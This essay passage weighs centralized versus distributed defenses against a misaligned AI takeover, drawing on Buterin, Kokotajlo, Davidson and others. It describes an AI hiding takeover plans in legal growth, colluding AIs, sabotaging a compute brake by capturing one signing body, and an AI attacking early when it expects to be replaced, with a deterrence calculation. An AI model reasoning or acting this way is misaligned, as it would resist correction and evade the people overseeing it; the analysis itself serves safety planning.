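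Kokotajlo argues that even if France built a power grid and computer networks that no AI could hack, it would still have to face an army of robots and drones if a misaligned AI already controlled the industries of the United States and China. He accepts that Buterin's measures could prevent a sudden and complete AI victory, but he doesn't think they would be enough to win the war that followed.

Buterin's protections could therefore help a lot against an attacker that relies on disease or hacking. They help much less against one that has already captured a major state, so defending against outside attack also depends on keeping AI out of the command systems of powerful countries.

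### Separate deals

An AI that can't seize a government might persuade its leaders or offer them something they want. In the earlier example of a society with ten parts, suppose the AI has a 30 percent chance of winning over each part. It then has a 97 percent chance of winning over at least one, but less than a 5 percent chance of winning over six or more. If a central government had the same 30 percent chance of giving in and did so, it would hand over everything at once.

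In this example, a distributed society is safer if the AI needs most of its parts, and much less safe if the AI needs only one. A town council may have little to offer, but a company that controls large data centers or a state with an army could be enough on its own. The Dutch provinces dealt with this danger by promising not to make separate treaties, and cities or companies could similarly promise not to make separate deals with AI systems.

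In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin suggests countering AI persuasion by giving people AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal only to them. Such an assistant could point out manipulation even if it were somewhat less capable than the persuading AI. Because universal adoption would be slow, he would start with politicians, officials and other important decision-makers. He also wants more varied information sources, so that no single one reaches everybody.

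Kokotajlo doubts that trustworthy assistants would exist in time. In his scenario, nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone by the time the decisive events occur. In the same discussion, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before they became a problem. He has a point, because companies usually don't build protection until customers ask for it. That is a reason to fund defensive assistants early, but it doesn't show that they can't work.

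People could also try to divide the AIs. Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, argues that one misaligned AI might gain more by exposing the others than by joining them. Humans can promise it a reward through courts and contracts they have a record of respecting, while AIs breaking the law together have less reason to trust one another. Finnveden thinks humans probably wouldn't offer enough, even if doing so would save them. Thane Ruthenis argues that people could never check or enforce a deal with a superintelligent AI, and that the AI would break the deal once it no longer needed them.

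The attack on Hugging Face gives Finnveden's fear of collusion some support, but the agents all belonged to one company, so it is little evidence of whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés is a better warning about how such cooperation can end, since Tlaxcala helped him defeat the Aztecs and then came under Spanish rule itself.

If deals with AIs are possible, a central government is better placed to make them because it can pass a law that binds everyone. An AI would have little reason to trust a promise from one province if the other provinces could break it.

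### Growth that looks like business

*My techno-optimism* notes that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and protecting itself. It might be able to do both legally for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that grows quickly and looks healthy by the usual measures while a growing share of its output serves AI systems instead of people. Such growth would make it much easier for an AI to hide that it was planning a takeover.

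Existing rules would catch little of this. A company that hires 10,000 workers has to pay wages, income taxes and social insurance, all of which leave records. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI labor has few equivalent requirements, so a company running 10,000 AI agents might leave much less evidence of what it is doing.

A central authority probably has its clearest advantage against an AI that buys computing power from many companies. Such an AI could be a small customer at each of fifty companies and a very large one in total, and only someone who saw all the records would know. The companies could pool their records without a government, but some would keep theirs private to protect their customers. Each company's own staff, though, are more likely than a central authority to notice that one customer is behaving oddly.

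Buterin himself proposes a central brake on computing power. In *d/acc* he says the critique he found most compelling was that strong AI may arrive before the world has built its defenses. If liability rules weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. To keep running, industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military. The signatures would authorize every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

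Under this design, a captor would need to control or deceive all three bodies to keep the machines running. But any one body could shut down the world's large AI systems by declining to sign, much as one Polish deputy could end a session of the Sejm. An attacker that wanted to disable the defenders' AI would therefore need to capture only one body. Requiring only two signatures would make this sabotage harder, but it would also make it easier to keep a dangerous system running.

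The brake works only while a dangerous AI needs large data centers. Buterin expects that AI requiring a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so he regards the brake as temporary. Once a dangerous AI can run on ordinary computers, someone would have to search those computers for it, and a central authority could do so only with the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes and Buterin wants to avoid.

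### What if the AI is too strong for either?

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski argues that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method of attack than any people have thought of. Planning against disease, hacking and persuasion one at a time might therefore miss the real danger. People would also depend on AI to develop defenses, and a group of misaligned AIs could fail to invent anything that would stop them.

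If an AI were that far ahead, neither a world government nor a thousand independent towns would likely survive its attack. The only useful defense would be prevention, either by not building the AI or by making sure it was aligned. Prevention may favor a central authority, for the reasons Bostrom gives.

The structure of society still matters, though, because a misaligned AI could also appear while it is weak enough for people to defeat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did real damage, but ordinary staff stopped them. There may be a wide range of AIs between those that any society could defeat and those that no society could, and within that range preparation would decide the result. Since nobody knows which case will arise, it makes sense to prepare for the cases in which preparation helps.

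A defense may also be useful without being strong enough to win. *My response to AI 2027* suggests that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that is already powerful. Suppose the AI values complete control at 1 and its present position at 0.6, and would lose everything in a failed attack. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent, so defenders could deter it by keeping the chance below that, even if an attack would still probably succeed.

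But if the AI expects its developers to replace it next month, its present position may be worth only 0.1, and it would do better to attack even with a 15 percent chance of success. It might also attack early if it sees the defenses improving. Deterrence works best on an AI that is patient and has a lot to lose, and people can't be sure that the AI they face will be like that.

Kokotajlo concedes that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. He still thinks people would be in a grim position once a company and a government trusted a misaligned superintelligence.

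### Who has the strongest defensive AI?

Kokotajlo would concentrate on keeping whichever AIs are strongest aligned at every stage. If they are, weaker misaligned ones may be tolerable. On this view, the number of governments or companies matters much less than who has the best system and whether people can trust it.

Buterin's reply depends on the leader's rivals keeping up. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest should be able to install filters and sensors in people's buildings. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he explained that when every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but when the growth rate itself rises, a small lead gets larger.

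The next table compares the two cases for a rival that starts with 80 percent of the leader's ability. In the accelerating case, each AI's growth rate is proportional to its current ability. The leader would then reach infinite ability after 24 months, which is impossible, so the last rows indicate only the direction of the trend.

| Months from the start | Rival's share of the leader's ability, exponential growth | Rival's share, accelerating growth |
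|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 12 | 80% | 67% |
| 18 | 80% | 50% |
| 22 | 80% | 25% |
| 23 | 80% | 14% |

Kokotajlo expects that defenders could not overcome a six-month lead. Davidson thinks six months may not matter, because putting new technology into factories, buildings and armies takes years even with AI. They disagree about how quickly AI can change the physical world. If Davidson is right, a rival has time to copy the leader's ideas before the leader can fully use them.

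Davidson also argues that Buterin's view is a reason to oppose merging all advanced AI development into one project. Suppose each project has a 70 percent chance of producing an aligned AI.

| | At least one AI is aligned | No AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 70% | 70% |
| Three independent projects | 97% | 34% |
| Three projects with the same flaws | 70% | 70% |

Three independent AI projects are much safer than one if a single aligned AI can protect everyone from the others, but much more dangerous if a single misaligned AI can ruin everyone. Buterin's argument depends on the first assumption and Bostrom's on the second.

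The last row reflects Demski's doubt that even hundreds of companies would be enough, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo adds that making an AI trustworthy takes time, so an aligned one would probably be more than three months behind its careless rivals. Having several projects then helps only if the careful one can stay close to the leader.

Defenders who aren't at the frontier may still benefit from AI that nobody else can switch off. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that hostility to openly published models becomes riskier if distributed defense matters, and Hugging Face's staff needed such a model when commercial ones refused to help. But attackers can also use open models, and another participant in the discussion notes that people already remove the models' safety training.

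Whoever has the strongest defensive AI also has a center worth capturing, because an attacker who took it over could reach everyone it protects.
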